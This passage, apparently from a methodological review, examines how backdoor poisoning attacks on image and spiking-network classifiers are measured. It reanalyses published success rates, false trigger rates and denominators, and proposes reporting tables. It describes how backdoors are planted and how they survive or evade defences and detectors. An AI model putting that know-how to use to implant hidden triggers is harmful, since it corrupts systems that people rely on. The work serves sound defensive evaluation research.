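Recall on the target class can even rise while the model gets worse. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters images of the target class but leaves their labels correct. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* found that these attacks raised accuracy on the target class and lowered it on the others. (The paper calls the target the "source class" because the poisoned images come from it.) The paper attributes this to the model mistaking clean images of other classes for the target, which would reduce precision on the target class.

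In other clean-label experiments, accuracy on the target class falls. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) added faint random noise to CIFAR-10 images of the target class. Raising the number of altered images from 1,000 to 4,000 lowered accuracy on that class from 91% to 88% and overall accuracy from 92% to 90%. CIFAR-10 has ten equally sized classes, so the target's 3-point drop accounts for only about 0.3 points of the overall drop, and most of the harm was in other classes.

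### Three source classes in T-Backdoor

Miah and colleagues report clean accuracy on the source classes separately, which few others do. They attacked a spiking neural network, whose units exchange brief pulses instead of continuous values. The data was CIFAR10-DVS, a set of recordings of ten kinds of object. Their source-restricted attack had three source classes and used cover samples from the other classes. The triggers delay the recording (latency), change its playback speed (rate) or swap some of its frames (jitter).

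| Trigger | Overall clean accuracy | Source-class clean accuracy | Attack success rate | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | 67.1% | 49.67% | 83.67% | 28.00% |
| Rate | 68.2% | 54.00% | 79.00% | 41.33% |
| Jitter | 67.4% | 51.67% | 80.67% | 26.83% |

These percentages fit a test set with 100 recordings per class. For example, 49.67% is 149 of the 300 source recordings. All three false trigger rates fit a pool of 600 recordings, but two are impossible with 700, so the rates probably exclude the target class.

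With equally sized classes, the latency model's accuracy on the other seven classes, including the target, is (10 × 67.1 − 3 × 49.67) ÷ 7 = 74.6%. So the model correctly classifies about three quarters of the untriggered recordings from these classes but only half of those from the source classes.

Poisoning may not explain all of this 25-point gap, because the source classes may have been hard to begin with. The paper doesn't report the clean model's accuracy on those classes, only its overall accuracy of 71.00%, which is 3.9 points higher than the latency model's. If poisoning didn't improve the other seven classes, the three source classes lost at most 3.9 × 10 ÷ 3 = 13 points on average. The clean model would then have scored at most 62.7% on the source classes and at least 74.6% on the others, so a gap of at least about 12 points would have existed before the attack. The same calculation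 gives a maximum loss of 9.3 points for the rate trigger and 12 for jitter.

Accuracy on the three source classes may have been lower even without the backdoor. In the usual CIFAR-10 numbering, these classes are automobiles, birds and cats, and classifiers tend to be less accurate on birds and cats.

However, the other classes may have improved. Cover samples gave the network extra correctly labelled examples of these classes, and poisoning may have made it more likely to output the target label, which would raise the target's recall. If the clean model had been 71% accurate on every class, the source classes would have lost 21 points and the others would have gained 3.6. Testing the clean model on the three source classes would answer the question, apart from sampling error. With 300 recordings, the standard error of the source-class accuracy is about 2.9 points.

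It also matters how the model labels the source recordings it misclassifies. The latency model gets 151 of the 300 wrong without the trigger. If it labels many of these as the target class, that class's precision is poor, and part of the 83.67% success rate would occur without the trigger.

An "accuracy excluding victim class" may not be measured on clean images, so it can't always be used to check for harm to the victim class. *NoiseAttack* (Miah, Icer and colleagues, 2024) reports this metric for an attack that uses faint random noise as the trigger. One CIFAR-10 model with a single source class had an overall clean accuracy of 93.05% and an accuracy excluding that class of 90.10%. If both figures came from the same clean test set, accuracy on the source class would be 10 × 93.05 − 9 × 90.10 = 119.6%, which is impossible. The second figure probably comes from images with the noise added,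 so it measures how well the model resists the trigger outside the source class.

### Where FLIP's changed labels fall

Dey and Islam also counted which images FLIP's 1,500 label changes affect. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class.

| Attack | Changed labels on source images | Share of the source class | Changed labels that name the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck→deer | 1,297 | 25.9% | 1,209 |
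| Dog→cat | 1,416 | 28.3% | 1,499 |

The attacker changed 3% of all labels but about a quarter of the truck labels. FLIP does not require this concentration, because it scores every training image and changes the labels with the highest scores.

Overall accuracy fell 3.1 points on truck→deer, from 92.57% to 89.47%. That could reflect a 3.1-point drop in every class or a 31-point drop on trucks alone. Neither Dey and Islam nor Jha and colleagues report clean accuracy by class in their main results.

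Jha and colleagues ran a comparison that helps narrow this range. They relabelled randomly chosen trucks as deer and measured how often the model labelled triggered trucks as deer. Because they chose the trucks without regard to the trigger, the model should label ordinary trucks as deer about equally often. Trucks are a tenth of the test set, so overall accuracy should fall by about a tenth of that rate.

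| Trucks relabelled as deer | Triggered trucks labelled as deer | Predicted fall in overall accuracy | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7.7% | 0.8 points | 0.7 points |
| 1,000 | 16.2% | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| 1,500 | 23.0% | 2.3 points | 2.3 points |
| 2,500 | 42.9% | 4.3 points | 4.7 points |
| 5,000 | 94.9% | 9.5 points | 9.4 points |

The predictions are all within half a point, so nearly all the lost accuracy seems to come from trucks labelled as deer. In the last row, every truck in the training data is labelled "deer". The model recognises hardly any trucks, yet its overall accuracy is still 83%.

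Relabelling 1,500 random trucks lowered accuracy on trucks by about 23 points. FLIP also made 1,500 changes, mostly to trucks, and lowered overall accuracy by a similar 2.5 points in the original experiments. A reasonable guess is that FLIP lowered accuracy on trucks by around 20 points. The actual figure could differ because FLIP chooses images for their effect on the backdoor, and 203 of its changes affect other classes.

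Label changes need not be concentrated in one class. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) treats such concentration as making a label-only attack easier to detect, and reports that its own false labels are spread fairly randomly over the original classes. Overall accuracy hardly distinguishes the two cases. When Jha and colleagues drew 5,000 images to relabel from all nine non-target classes, overall accuracy was 84.80%, less than 2 points above that of the model that had almost entirely lost the ability to recognize trucks. If the whole loss fell on those nine classes, their accuracy dropped by about 8 points each on average.

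A defence can also lower accuracy on a single class. After Dey and Islam deleted suspicious images and retrained, overall accuracy in the dog→cat experiment was 91.88%, 0.69 points below the clean model. That drop could still mean a loss of nearly 7 points on dogs or on cats, if their method deleted many unusual but correctly labelled pictures of that class.

### Unequal classes

When classes differ in size, the dilution depends on the harmed class's share of the test set:

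fall in overall accuracy = share of the test set × *d*

The traffic-sign training data in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* has 26,640 images, with 150 to 1,500 per class. In a test set with the same proportions, a 20-point drop in accuracy on the most common sign would lower overall accuracy by 1.1 points, and the same drop on the rarest sign would lower it by 0.1 points.

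*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) shows how overall accuracy can hide harm to one class, using a label-flipping attack on a classifier whose data is about 3% trucks. Changing 48 training labels made the model classify 95.7% of trucks as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The paper argues that misclassifying every example of a class can lower overall accuracy by at most that class's share of the data. Strictly, this means its share of the test set, and the bound doesn't include any accuracy lost on other classes.

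Even so, one would expect such a collapse to lower overall clean accuracy by up to 2.9 points, but the reported drop was zero. Accuracy on other classes may have improved, or the clean model may already have misclassified many trucks as something other than cars. Trucks may also have been rarer in the test set. The clean model's accuracy on trucks would help distinguish these explanations.

A balanced test set gives rare classes more weight, but different models can still have the same average accuracy. *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* tested all-to-one backdoors on ten classes with very unequal amounts of training data. In one comparison, two backdoored models each had an overall accuracy of 64.20%.

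| Attack | Three common classes | Three medium classes | Four rare classes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-aware trigger | 90.00% | 66.67% | 43.00% | 64.20% |
| Wave-pattern trigger | 92.00% | 70.00% | 39.00% | 64.20% |

The overall figures match an average that gives each of the ten classes equal weight. If the test set contained 80% common, 15% medium and 5% rare images, the same models would score 84.2% and 86.1%. The model that is worse on rare classes would then look better. The backdoor didn't necessarily cause the low accuracy on rare classes, since a clean model trained on so few examples would probably also do poorly on them.

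Khan and Abusaqer also report macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into one score for each class and then averages the scores with equal weight, so common classes don't dominate the result. But with ten classes, each contributes only a tenth of the average, so severe harm to one can still look like a small change.

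## Why are published success rates unreliable for comparing payloads?

Miah and colleagues report success rates near 100% when their timing triggers send every class to one target, and 79% to 84% when the backdoor is source-restricted. The difference can be attributed to source restriction only if both rates count comparable inputs and the two models differ only in their payload. Published comparisons often fail to meet one of these conditions, sometimes within a single table.

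### Recovering denominators from rounding

Miah and colleagues define attack success as the model's accuracy on poisoned samples, which leaves unclear whether recordings of the target class count. Their percentages suggest an answer, because a rate over all 1,000 recordings is always a multiple of 0.1%, while a rate over the 900 outside the target class rarely is. For example, 899 out of 900 rounds to 99.89%.

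The paper's CIFAR10-DVS test set has 1,000 recordings, 100 of them from the target class. The paper uses this set to compare its own triggers with three older ones that add a visible patch to the recording. The table lists the distinct success rates below 100% for undefended models and six defence settings.

| Triggers | Distinct rates below 100% | Number of recordings that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Older patch triggers | 62.30%, 81.40%, 87.50%, 99.10%, 99.90% | 1,000 |
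| New timing triggers | 3.33%, 96.78%, 98.33%, 98.56%, 98.67%, 98.78%, 99.00%, 99.67%, 99.89% | 900 |

Only one in nine of the rates possible with 900 recordings is a multiple of 0.1%, so five such rates in a row would occur by chance about once in 59,000 times. In the second row, only the 99.00% rate is possible with 1,000 recordings.

The same split appears on N-Caltech101, which has 101 kinds of object. The older triggers' rates fit fractions of 823, and the new triggers' rates fit fractions of 777. The 46 missing recordings are almost certainly the target class, because 46 ÷ 823 is 5.59%, exactly the clean accuracy of the three pruned models that seemed to give every input the target label. The third dataset, N-MNIST, can't be checked this way because it has 10,000 test recordings, and every percentage with two decimals is a possible fraction of 10,000.

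So the paper probably reports an all-inputs rate for the older triggers and a non-target rate for the new ones. This is an inference from rounding, and checking the evaluation code could confirm or refute it. One figure elsewhere in the paper doesn't fit. When Miah and colleagues varied the amount of poisoned data, they reported a success rate of 98.5% for one latency trigger, but no count out of 900 rounds to 98.5%. The figure might be a typing error, or that experiment might have used a different test set.

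The mismatch hardly matters for undefended models. Their lowest success rate is 92.83%, for the older "smart" trigger on N-Caltech101. Removing 46 correctly labelled target recordings would lower it only to 92.4%.

Counting target-class recordings matters more after a defence. After fine-tuning, which continues the training on clean data, the older smart trigger had a success rate of 30.26% and the latency trigger 26.13%, but this difference may come entirely from target-class recordings. The smart trigger's rate is 249 of 823 recordings. If 46 of those 249 were target-class recordings with their correct label, the trigger worked on 203 of the other 777, or 26.13%, and the two backdoors survived equally well.

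### One target or five

The denominators also seem to change with the payload. Miah and colleagues planted up to five timing triggers in one model, each with its own target, and the success rates in these experiments are consistent with dividing by the full test set. With 5% of the CIFAR10-DVS training data poisoned, two of the five triggers had success rates of 99.5% and 96.5%, and no whole number of successes out of 900 recordings rounds to either rate.

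The weakest of the five triggers, a jitter trigger, worked 18.8% of the time. A jitter trigger on its own, also with 5% of the data poisoned, worked 98.7% of the time. Sharing the model with four other triggers therefore appears to lower its success rate by about 80 percentage points.

Much of that gap has other causes. The 5% poisoning rate covers all five triggers, so each got about 1% if the attacker divided it equally. A lone jitter trigger with 1% poisoning worked only 52.2% of the time. The 18.8% also seems to include recordings that already belong to the target class. If the model labelled between 70% and 100% of those correctly, the trigger worked on only about 10% to 13% of the others. The fairer comparison is therefore 52.2% against 10% to 13%, a difference of around 40 points. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the payload's effect, because the lone trigger swapped one pair of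 frames and the shared one swapped three.

*BadSNN* (2026) describes an attack that changes the settings of a spiking network's neurons during training, and presents it as stronger than earlier attacks that poison the data. When Miah and colleagues reran it, they reported success rates of only 8.44% on CIFAR10-DVS and 0.44% on N-Caltech101. The N-Caltech101 rate doesn't correspond to a whole number of recordings out of either 823 or 777, and neither does the model's 62.66% clean accuracy on CIFAR10-DVS out of 1,000, so these rates probably come from other test sets. Different denominators can't explain why the attack scored more than 90 points below the timing triggers, but success rates this low raise doubt about whether the rerun used suitable settings.

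### The same recipe, different results

Tang and colleagues used the same basic method as the *CASSOCK* baseline, with one source class and cover samples, on the same traffic-sign dataset. Their lowest reported false trigger rate is 4.7%, while the baseline's rate is 15.1%.

The set-ups differ in several ways. The image counts below are estimates that assume about 40,000 training images and equal classes.

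| | Tang and colleagues | *CASSOCK* baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images | 2% of the training set, about 800 | 5% of one class, about 45 |
| Cover samples | 1% of the training set, about 400 | 5% of the non-source classes, about 1,900 |
| What counts as a misfire | "Misclassified", perhaps any wrong label | The target label |
| Attack success rate | 98.0% | 93.44% |
| False trigger rate | 4.7% | 15.1% |

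These differences should make the *CASSOCK* rate the lower one, but it is higher. Counting any wrong label can only raise a rate, so a common definition would probably widen the gap. In the *CASSOCK* experiments, false triggering also fell with more cover samples and with fewer poisoned ones, and their baseline has the advantage in both respects. Sampling error is about 0.8 points for 2,000 images, too small to explain the gap. The remaining possible explanations are the trigger pattern, the network, the choice of signs and the details of training, which nobody has varied one at a time.

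How good a new attack looks depends on what it is compared with. The transparency variant in *CASSOCK* has a false trigger rate of 2.3% on traffic signs, which is less than a sixth of the rate for the paper's own baseline but about half of Tang and colleagues' 4.7%. The comparison with the paper's own baseline is better because both attacks went through the same procedure, but it would overstate the improvement if that baseline was poorly tuned.

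In *TROJANZOO* (2020), Pang, Zhang and colleagues objected that researchers tested attacks under varying configurations, which made their conclusions impossible to compare. For example, two attacks had been tested with different triggers, datasets and networks. They built a shared platform to remove such differences. But their formal description of an attack sends every triggered input to one target class, and they define the success rate as successful trials divided by total trials. Anyone running a source-restricted attack on such a platform would still have to decide which classes to include in the trials.

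Success rates can differ between studies even when they use the same metric. Dey and Islam repeated three of Jha and colleagues' results for FLIP, the attack that changes only labels, using the same metrics, dataset, type of network and number of changed labels.

| Setting | Published clean accuracy | Repeated clean accuracy | Published success | Repeated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 92.38% | 92.57% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
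| Wave-pattern trigger | 89.87% | 89.47% | 99.8% | 99.73% |
| Corner-patch trigger | 89.91% | 89.94% | 99.9% | 32.4% |

The first two rows agree closely, so published rates can be reproducible. The third differs by 67.5 points. Dey and Islam explain that they put a nine-pixel patch in one corner, whereas the published result used all four corners. They accept that the two results aren't directly comparable and draw no conclusions about defences from the difference.

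Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't run the four-corner version to confirm it. If the changed labels had been optimised for four patches, testing with one would measure an incomplete trigger instead of a weak attack. The clean accuracies differ by only 0.03 points, which shows that a match on clean accuracy is little evidence that someone has reproduced the backdoor.

### Rivals that were source-specific in name

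Cheng and colleagues tested whether detectors find LOTUS, their attack with a separate trigger for each group of source images, less often than they find other attacks. Because LOTUS has one source class, they retrained seven earlier attacks in what they call a label-specific setting. They added each attack's trigger to CIFAR-10 airplane images and relabelled the images as trucks.

LOTUS was trained with cover samples, which are triggered images from other classes that the model learns to label correctly. The LOTUS paper doesn't mention cover samples for the seven rival attacks, and it reports how often the trigger fires on other classes only for LOTUS.

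The rival attacks may therefore have been much closer to all-to-one backdoors than the name suggests. Cheng and colleagues themselves argue that simple data poisoning can't confine a trigger to its source class, because the model learns to output the target class whenever the trigger is present. Tang and colleagues' traffic-sign backdoor came close to doing this when the attacker used no cover samples.

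This may not have changed the detection results much. Each detector received 100 clean airplane pictures and searched for a pattern that changes their label, so a trigger that also fired on frogs would not have helped the search directly. Cover samples also did fairly little harm to PT-RED, which searches in a similar way. Still, three of the four detectors missed two of the seven rivals as well as LOTUS, so only the results from the fourth, FeatRE, support the claim that LOTUS is harder to find than all seven. Testing FeatRE on a rival that also had cover samples would help show whether the separate triggers explain that result.

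The payload matters more in the second comparison, which measures how much of each backdoor remains after attempts to remove it. The table shows LOTUS and three of the attacks it was compared with.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Adversarial neuron pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.00% | 1.74% | 0.32% |
| LIRA | 100.00% | 2.19% | 37.91% |
| DFST | 99.97% | 22.86% | 36.17% |
| LOTUS | 93.80% | 46.90% | 34.90% |

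The rounding of the published rates is again evidence of how many images were tested. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test airplanes, and every LOTUS rate in this comparison is a multiple of 0.1%. Most of the rival attacks' rates are not, so they come either from more images or from averages over many runs. All 28 of the rival attacks' rates after a defence fit fractions of 9,000, the number of test images outside the target class. One of their undefended rates, 99.65%, does not, so this evidence is weaker than it was for the timing triggers.

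If the other attacks' rates do cover nine classes, the comparison is between a source-restricted backdoor and attacks tested as all-to-one. LOTUS might survive better because it uses separate triggers, as Cheng and colleagues believe, or because backdoors that depend on the source class are generally harder to remove. Testing an ordinary source-restricted backdoor, with one trigger and cover samples, would help distinguish these explanations.

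They also conclude that LOTUS outperforms every other attack, which is true for three of the four defences. After adversarial neuron pruning, LIRA and DFST kept higher success rates. The margins are only 3.0 and 1.3 points, and the standard error of a 34.9% rate on 1,000 images is 1.5 points, so a different pool of test images could easily reverse the order.

### Some payloads can't reach 100%

An all-to-one backdoor can work perfectly on a model that classifies untriggered inputs poorly, because the model only has to detect the trigger. One of the models that Miah and colleagues trained correctly classified only 71.2% of untriggered CIFAR10-DVS recordings, but its playback-speed trigger worked every time.

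An all-to-all backdoor also succeeds only if the model recognises the original class. In the four-person example, the payload relabels the administrator as "accountant" and the accountant as "receptionist". If the model mistakes the administrator for the accountant, it will output "receptionist", and the attack fails even though the trigger activated the backdoor.

More generally, suppose the model first recognises the class and then looks up the label that the attacker assigned to it. The attack succeeds whenever the model picks the right class, or a wrong class with the same assigned label. So:

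highest possible success rate = share of triggered images that the model places in the right group

where a group is a set of classes with the same assigned label. An all-to-one backdoor has a single group, so the limit is 100%. In an all-to-all backdoor every class is its own group, and the limit is the model's accuracy at recognising triggered images. A few lucky errors can push the measured rate above this limit, for example when a model that ignores the trigger happens to confuse a class with its assigned label.

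Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, studied the range between these two payloads. They put a small white square on CIFAR-10 images and varied the number of target classes. With 0.2% of the training data poisoned, the success rate was 87.8% for one target, 50.7% for five and 43.8% for ten.

The clean model's accuracy was 91.7%, so the highest possible success rate with ten targets is probably around 92%. This limit can explain only a small part of the 44-point gap between the success rates for one target (87.8%) and ten (43.8%). Dividing 43.8% by 91.7% to adjust for the limit gives 47.8%, which is still far below 87.8%.

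A larger part of the difference probably comes from the number of poisoned images available for learning each mapping. Poisoning 0.2% of 50,000 training images gives 100 poisoned images, which all teach the same mapping if there is one target but leave only about ten images per mapping if there are ten.

The results for five targets fit this idea. Wang, Tian and colleagues designed a better way of assigning targets, which reached 87.7% with 1% poisoning, or about 100 images per target. One target achieved almost exactly the same result with 100 images. The match is partly luck, since the better assignment also helped, but it shows that comparing payloads at the same poisoning rate can be unfair.

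Choosing targets well raised the success rate by itself from 50.7% to 73.0%, with five targets and 0.2% poisoning. The method puts similar classes in the same group and gives each group a target that looks very different. In one assignment, cats and dogs both have "truck" as their target, so a model that confuses cats with dogs still outputs the attacker's label. Two papers could both report a "five-target attack" on CIFAR-10 and differ by 20 points in success rate because they grouped the classes differently.

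The trigger can also lower the limit. In their five-target tests, Wang, Tian and colleagues found that triggers that replace a few pixels did better than triggers blended over the whole image. They suggest that blended triggers interfere with recognising the original class. If so, the relevant accuracy is the accuracy on triggered images. Researchers studying all-to-all backdoors could measure it by adding the trigger to test images and running a clean model on them.

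The same limit applies more loosely to source-restricted backdoors, because the model only has to distinguish source-class inputs from others, which can be easier than identifying the exact class. On CIFAR-10, the best *CASSOCK* variant succeeded on 96.33% of source images, although the models' overall accuracy was in the mid-80s. But success far above source-class accuracy can also be a warning. Miah and colleagues' source-restricted latency backdoor must have fired on at least 102 of the 300 source recordings that the model couldn't classify correctly without the trigger, so it can't have depended on recognising the exact class.

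### What changed in Hidden Trigger besides the payload

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) reports success rates for two payloads. The attacker never shows the trigger during training, but slightly alters pictures of the target class so that, inside the network, they resemble triggered pictures of a source class. The altered pictures keep their correct label. On a classifier with 20 classes, the attack succeeded 69.3% of the time with one source class and 30.7% when any class could be the source.

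The success rate for attacking many classes is less than half the rate for attacking one, but the two experiments differ in more than the goal, so the gap can't be attributed to the goal alone.

| | One source category | Any source category |
|---|---|---|
| Altered training pictures | 400, imitating one category | 400, imitating many categories |
| Triggered test pictures | The source category only, about 50 per experiment | Every category except the target, about 950 |
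| Clean accuracy reported | 84.3%, source category only | 88.5%, on clean images generally |
| Success rate | 69.3% ± 14.8 | 30.7% ± 6.3 |

When the attack must work from any source category, the 400 altered pictures have to represent 19 categories, or about 21 pictures each if the attacker spreads them evenly. Saha and colleagues give essentially the same explanation, that a small set of pictures can't represent such varied sources. Their results therefore compare the payloads at a fixed total number of altered pictures. They don't establish that the any-source payload would stay weaker if the attacker could use 400 pictures for every category.

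Other changes to the set-up affect the success rate almost as much as the payload does. Saha and colleagues also ran the single-source attack on classifiers with different numbers of categories, using 400 altered pictures each time. With two categories, they report 21.4% accuracy on triggered source pictures. Every error in that case is a success for the attacker, because there is only one other label, so the success rate is 78.6%.

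| Number of categories | Payload | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | One source | 78.6% |
| 20 | One source | 69.3% |
| 1,000 | One source | 36% |
| 20 | Any source | 30.7% |

Increasing the number of categories from 20 to 1,000 lowered the success rate by 33 points with the same payload, and changing the payload lowered it by 39 points. A reader who compared the 36% from one paper with the 30.7% from another would conclude that the number of source categories hardly matters. Using more altered pictures also raises the success rate. With 1,000 of them, the rate on the 1,000-category classifier rose from 36% to 63.4%.

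The two rates also come from different test sets, since the 69.3% is a source-only rate and the 30.7% is a non-target rate. If the single-source trigger never fired on the other 18 categories, its non-target rate would be 69.3 ÷ 19 = 3.6%. If it fired on 28.6% of the images in those categories, its non-target rate would be 30.7%, the same as for the attack designed to work on every category. Either is possible, because Saha and colleagues didn't test the single-source models on other triggered categories. Nothing in the attack teaches the model to leave those categories alone, so "single-source" describes how the attacker made the poisoned pictures but may not describe how the model behaves.

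### When the conventions stop mattering

Some researchers avoid the problem by not ranking attacks that have different payloads. *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations*, which tests all-to-one backdoors, does not compare directly with LOTUS. This is sensible when the alternative is to retrain LOTUS for a payload it wasn't designed for.

In other cases a comparison is possible even with imperfect reporting, because an all-to-one rate close enough to 100% limits how badly the backdoor can have done on any subset of the classes. The all-to-one latency trigger of Miah and colleagues seems to have failed on one CIFAR10-DVS recording out of 900. Even if that recording belonged to one of the three classes they later used as sources, the trigger worked on 299 of the 300 recordings in those classes, or 99.67%. The source-restricted version worked on 83.67% of them.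 For the jitter trigger, the same reasoning gives at least 96.3% against 80.67%, so the choice of denominator can't explain either gap.

The gap of about 16 points for both triggers is therefore real, and is probably the best evidence in these papers that restricting a backdoor lowers its success rate. Cover samples would explain the gap, since adding more of them also lowered attack success in the *CASSOCK* experiments. But Miah and colleagues don't state how much data they poisoned or how strong the trigger was in the source-restricted runs. With only 1% poisoning, their all-to-one latency trigger worked 75.7% of the time, less often than the restricted one, so a difference in the amount of poisoned data could explain the whole gap.

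## What would a paper have to report for its results to be comparable?

A reader had to work backwards from the rounding of Miah and colleagues' percentages to find out which recordings they had counted. A table of counts would have shown this directly. Several benchmarks and surveys recommend what backdoor papers should report, but they mostly don't specify which triggered inputs to count.

### What existing proposals ask for

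*SoK* reviews 183 papers on defences and lists the lack of standard terminology and consistent reporting as an open challenge. An attack success rate was reported for about 65% of the defences at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences, but clean accuracy was reported for only 48% and 39%, respectively. Its recommendations include publishing code and testing each defence on a model that has no backdoor.

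Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, recommend "comprehensive metrics", meaning clean accuracy and attack success at several trigger strengths and poisoning rates. They define attack success over the whole test set. Taken literally, this is the all-inputs rate, which is 27.3% in the ten-class example. They ask for false-positive figures only for detectors.

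For text classifiers, *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) recommends measuring how much the trigger changes a text's meaning, so that testers don't attribute errors caused by that change to the backdoor. A clean-model baseline serves a similar purpose.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, give the most detailed recommendations for reporting variation. They study models that several organisations train together, each holding different information about the same people. They ask for results by class, and for the mean and variance of the success rate over random seeds and over epochs (passes through the training data). Their analysis by class varies the target class, but a paper on source-restricted backdoors would also need to report results for each true class.

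The data published with *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to what a reader would need. The paper's reporting template covers the threat model, poisoning rate, clean accuracy, attack success rate, and measurements of how visible the attack is in the images and inside the network, but the data also includes predictions, original labels, target labels and random seeds. If the stored predictions cover triggered images from every class, a reader could use them to build the triggered confusion matrix. BackdoorBench (Wu and colleagues) also offers a confusion matrix, but as an optional analysis tool outside its five standard metrics.

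None of these proposals asks for the false trigger rate on non-source classes.

### Four tables

The procedure below would fill that gap. Zhao and colleagues recommend the repeated runs in step 6. The other steps, as a set, don't come from a published proposal. They follow from the problems in the worked examples and published results above.

1. Before training, name the source classes, the target class and the non-source classes that will supply cover samples. Leave some non-source classes uncovered, including one that resembles the source.
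2. Train a poisoned model and a clean model with the same architecture and training procedure. If the study tests a defence, apply it to both.
3. Add the trigger to every held-out test image of every class, including the target class. Keep a copy of each image without the trigger.
4. Run both models on both sets of images and count the labels in four confusion matrices.
5. Calculate every rate from these matrices and print the formula next to it.
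6. Repeat the training with new random seeds and, if possible, with other source and target classes. Publish the counts for each model separately.

| Model | Images without the trigger | Images with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | Clean accuracy for each class, and precision for the target class | Attack success and false triggering for each class |
| Clean | Normal accuracy and normal confusion between classes | Clean-model baseline for each class |

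With these tables, readers can calculate the rate they want, whichever convention the paper uses. If a paper reports the source-only rate of 95.0%, a reader who wants the non-target rate can add up the target column outside the target row and divide the total, 1,750, by 9,000. The same table gives the false trigger rate for all non-source classes or only the uncovered ones, with or without counting other wrong labels.

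The tables aren't enough to apply conventions that select individual images, such as counting only those the model classified correctly before the trigger was added. They show how many photographs the model got right without the glasses and how many attacks worked with them, but not how many photographs are in both groups. The tables also can't be used to apply a confidence threshold, because a confusion matrix contains no scores.

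A file with one line per test image solves both problems. Each line needs the true class and the four predicted labels, preferably with their confidence scores. This is also the most practical format for a thousand classes. With a test set of 50,000 images, the file would have 50,000 lines, while each confusion matrix would have a million cells, at least 950,000 of them empty.

The paper itself can print a much shorter table, with one row each for the source classes, the worst non-source class, the other non-source classes and the target class. It needs only four columns, giving the number of images and how many of them got the target label, the correct label and any other label. In the target class row, the target label is also the correct label, so those images should be counted only once.

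### Sampling error

The published rates for the source-restricted latency backdoor of Miah and colleagues fit 251 successes on 300 source recordings and 168 misfires on 600 non-source recordings. If each recording is an independent trial, a rate *p* measured on *n* recordings has this standard error:

standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. The third row below shows how much wider the interval would be for a single class with the same misfire rate.

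| Count | Rate | Margin | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 251 of 300 | 83.67% | ±4.2 points | 79.5% to 87.8% |
| 168 of 600 | 28.00% | ±3.6 points | 24.4% to 31.6% |
| 28 of 100 | 28.00% | ±8.8 points | 19.2% to 36.8% |

The formula is unsuitable when a tester sees no misfires, because it gives a standard error of zero. The tester can instead calculate the true misfire rate at which 100 images would have only a 5% chance of producing no misfires. Setting (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 3.0%. A result of "0%" on 100 images is therefore compatible with a backdoor that misfires on up to about 3% of such images. For *n* images without a misfire, the bound is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 such images.

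Both calculations assume that the images are independent. Ten photographs of the accountant from the same afternoon provide less information than ten from different days, so the formula would understate the uncertainty.

### What a "±" leaves out

These intervals describe one trained model and don't cover how the rate would change with retraining, a different pair of classes or a different trigger.

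Retraining alone can change the measured success rate a great deal. Zhao and colleagues tracked an attack called BAEVFL during training and found that its success rate fell from 100% to 0% within two consecutive epochs, then returned to 100% two epochs later. Changing the random seed also changed the pattern. A tester who stopped training when the rate was 100% would have reported a perfect attack with a very narrow sampling interval, and testing that model on more images would not have revealed the instability. This is an extreme case from an unusual kind of training.

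The "±" in a machine-learning paper usually describes the spread between training runs. *Diversity Matters* (2026), a study of how to choose which images to poison, reports an accuracy of 94.38% ± 0.13 for unpoisoned models on CIFAR-10. The test set has 10,000 images, so the standard error from sampling them is 0.23 points, which is larger than the reported spread. The "±" evidently leaves out most of the sampling error. This would happen if every run used the same test images, because an unusually easy test set would raise every run's accuracy.

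*Diversity Matters* uses the same seeds for every selection method within each combination of dataset and attack. This makes comparisons between methods more reliable, since a lucky seed may help all of them. Sharing seeds doesn't show whether the same method would perform best with a different target class.

Other figures combine several kinds of variation. In Saha and colleagues' single-source experiments, the attack succeeded 69.3% ± 14.8 of the time, with about 50 test pictures per experiment. Sampling 50 pictures would by itself produce a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. If the 14.8 is the standard deviation between experiments, the remaining √(14.8² − 6.5²), or about 13 points, must come from differences between the experiments, such as the choice of categories and the training run. We can't tell from the published figure how much each of these contributed.

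Pang and colleagues average over ten models with 100 test inputs each, and report a success rate of 72.4% with a simple patch on CIFAR-10. The margin of error depends on how much the true success rate varies between models. It would be about ±3 points if every model had the same true rate, since the tests would then amount to 1,000 independent trials, but about ±7 if the rate varied with a standard deviation of 10 points. In that case, testing each model on more inputs would hardly reduce the margin, because most of the uncertainty would come from having only ten models.

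Yang and colleagues also trained ten backdoored models for each attack, with randomly chosen target classes. This covers more situations than ten runs with the same target, but if one model has unusual results, a reader can't tell whether the class or the run is responsible. Training three models for each of five class pairs would separate the two, but would require 15 training runs.

Averaging over target classes can even hide whether a backdoor works at all. Zhao and colleagues report class-averaged success rates for BAEVFL of 5.56% on a dataset with 18 classes and 33.33% on one with three, almost exactly 1 in 18 and 1 in 3. If the averages are over target classes, an attack that always worked for one target and never for the others would produce these rates. So would a trigger with no effect, if the testers counted all inputs, because every input gets exactly one label and the shares for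 all the possible targets add up to 100%. Separate counts for each target would distinguish the two cases.

### Could one number replace the tables?

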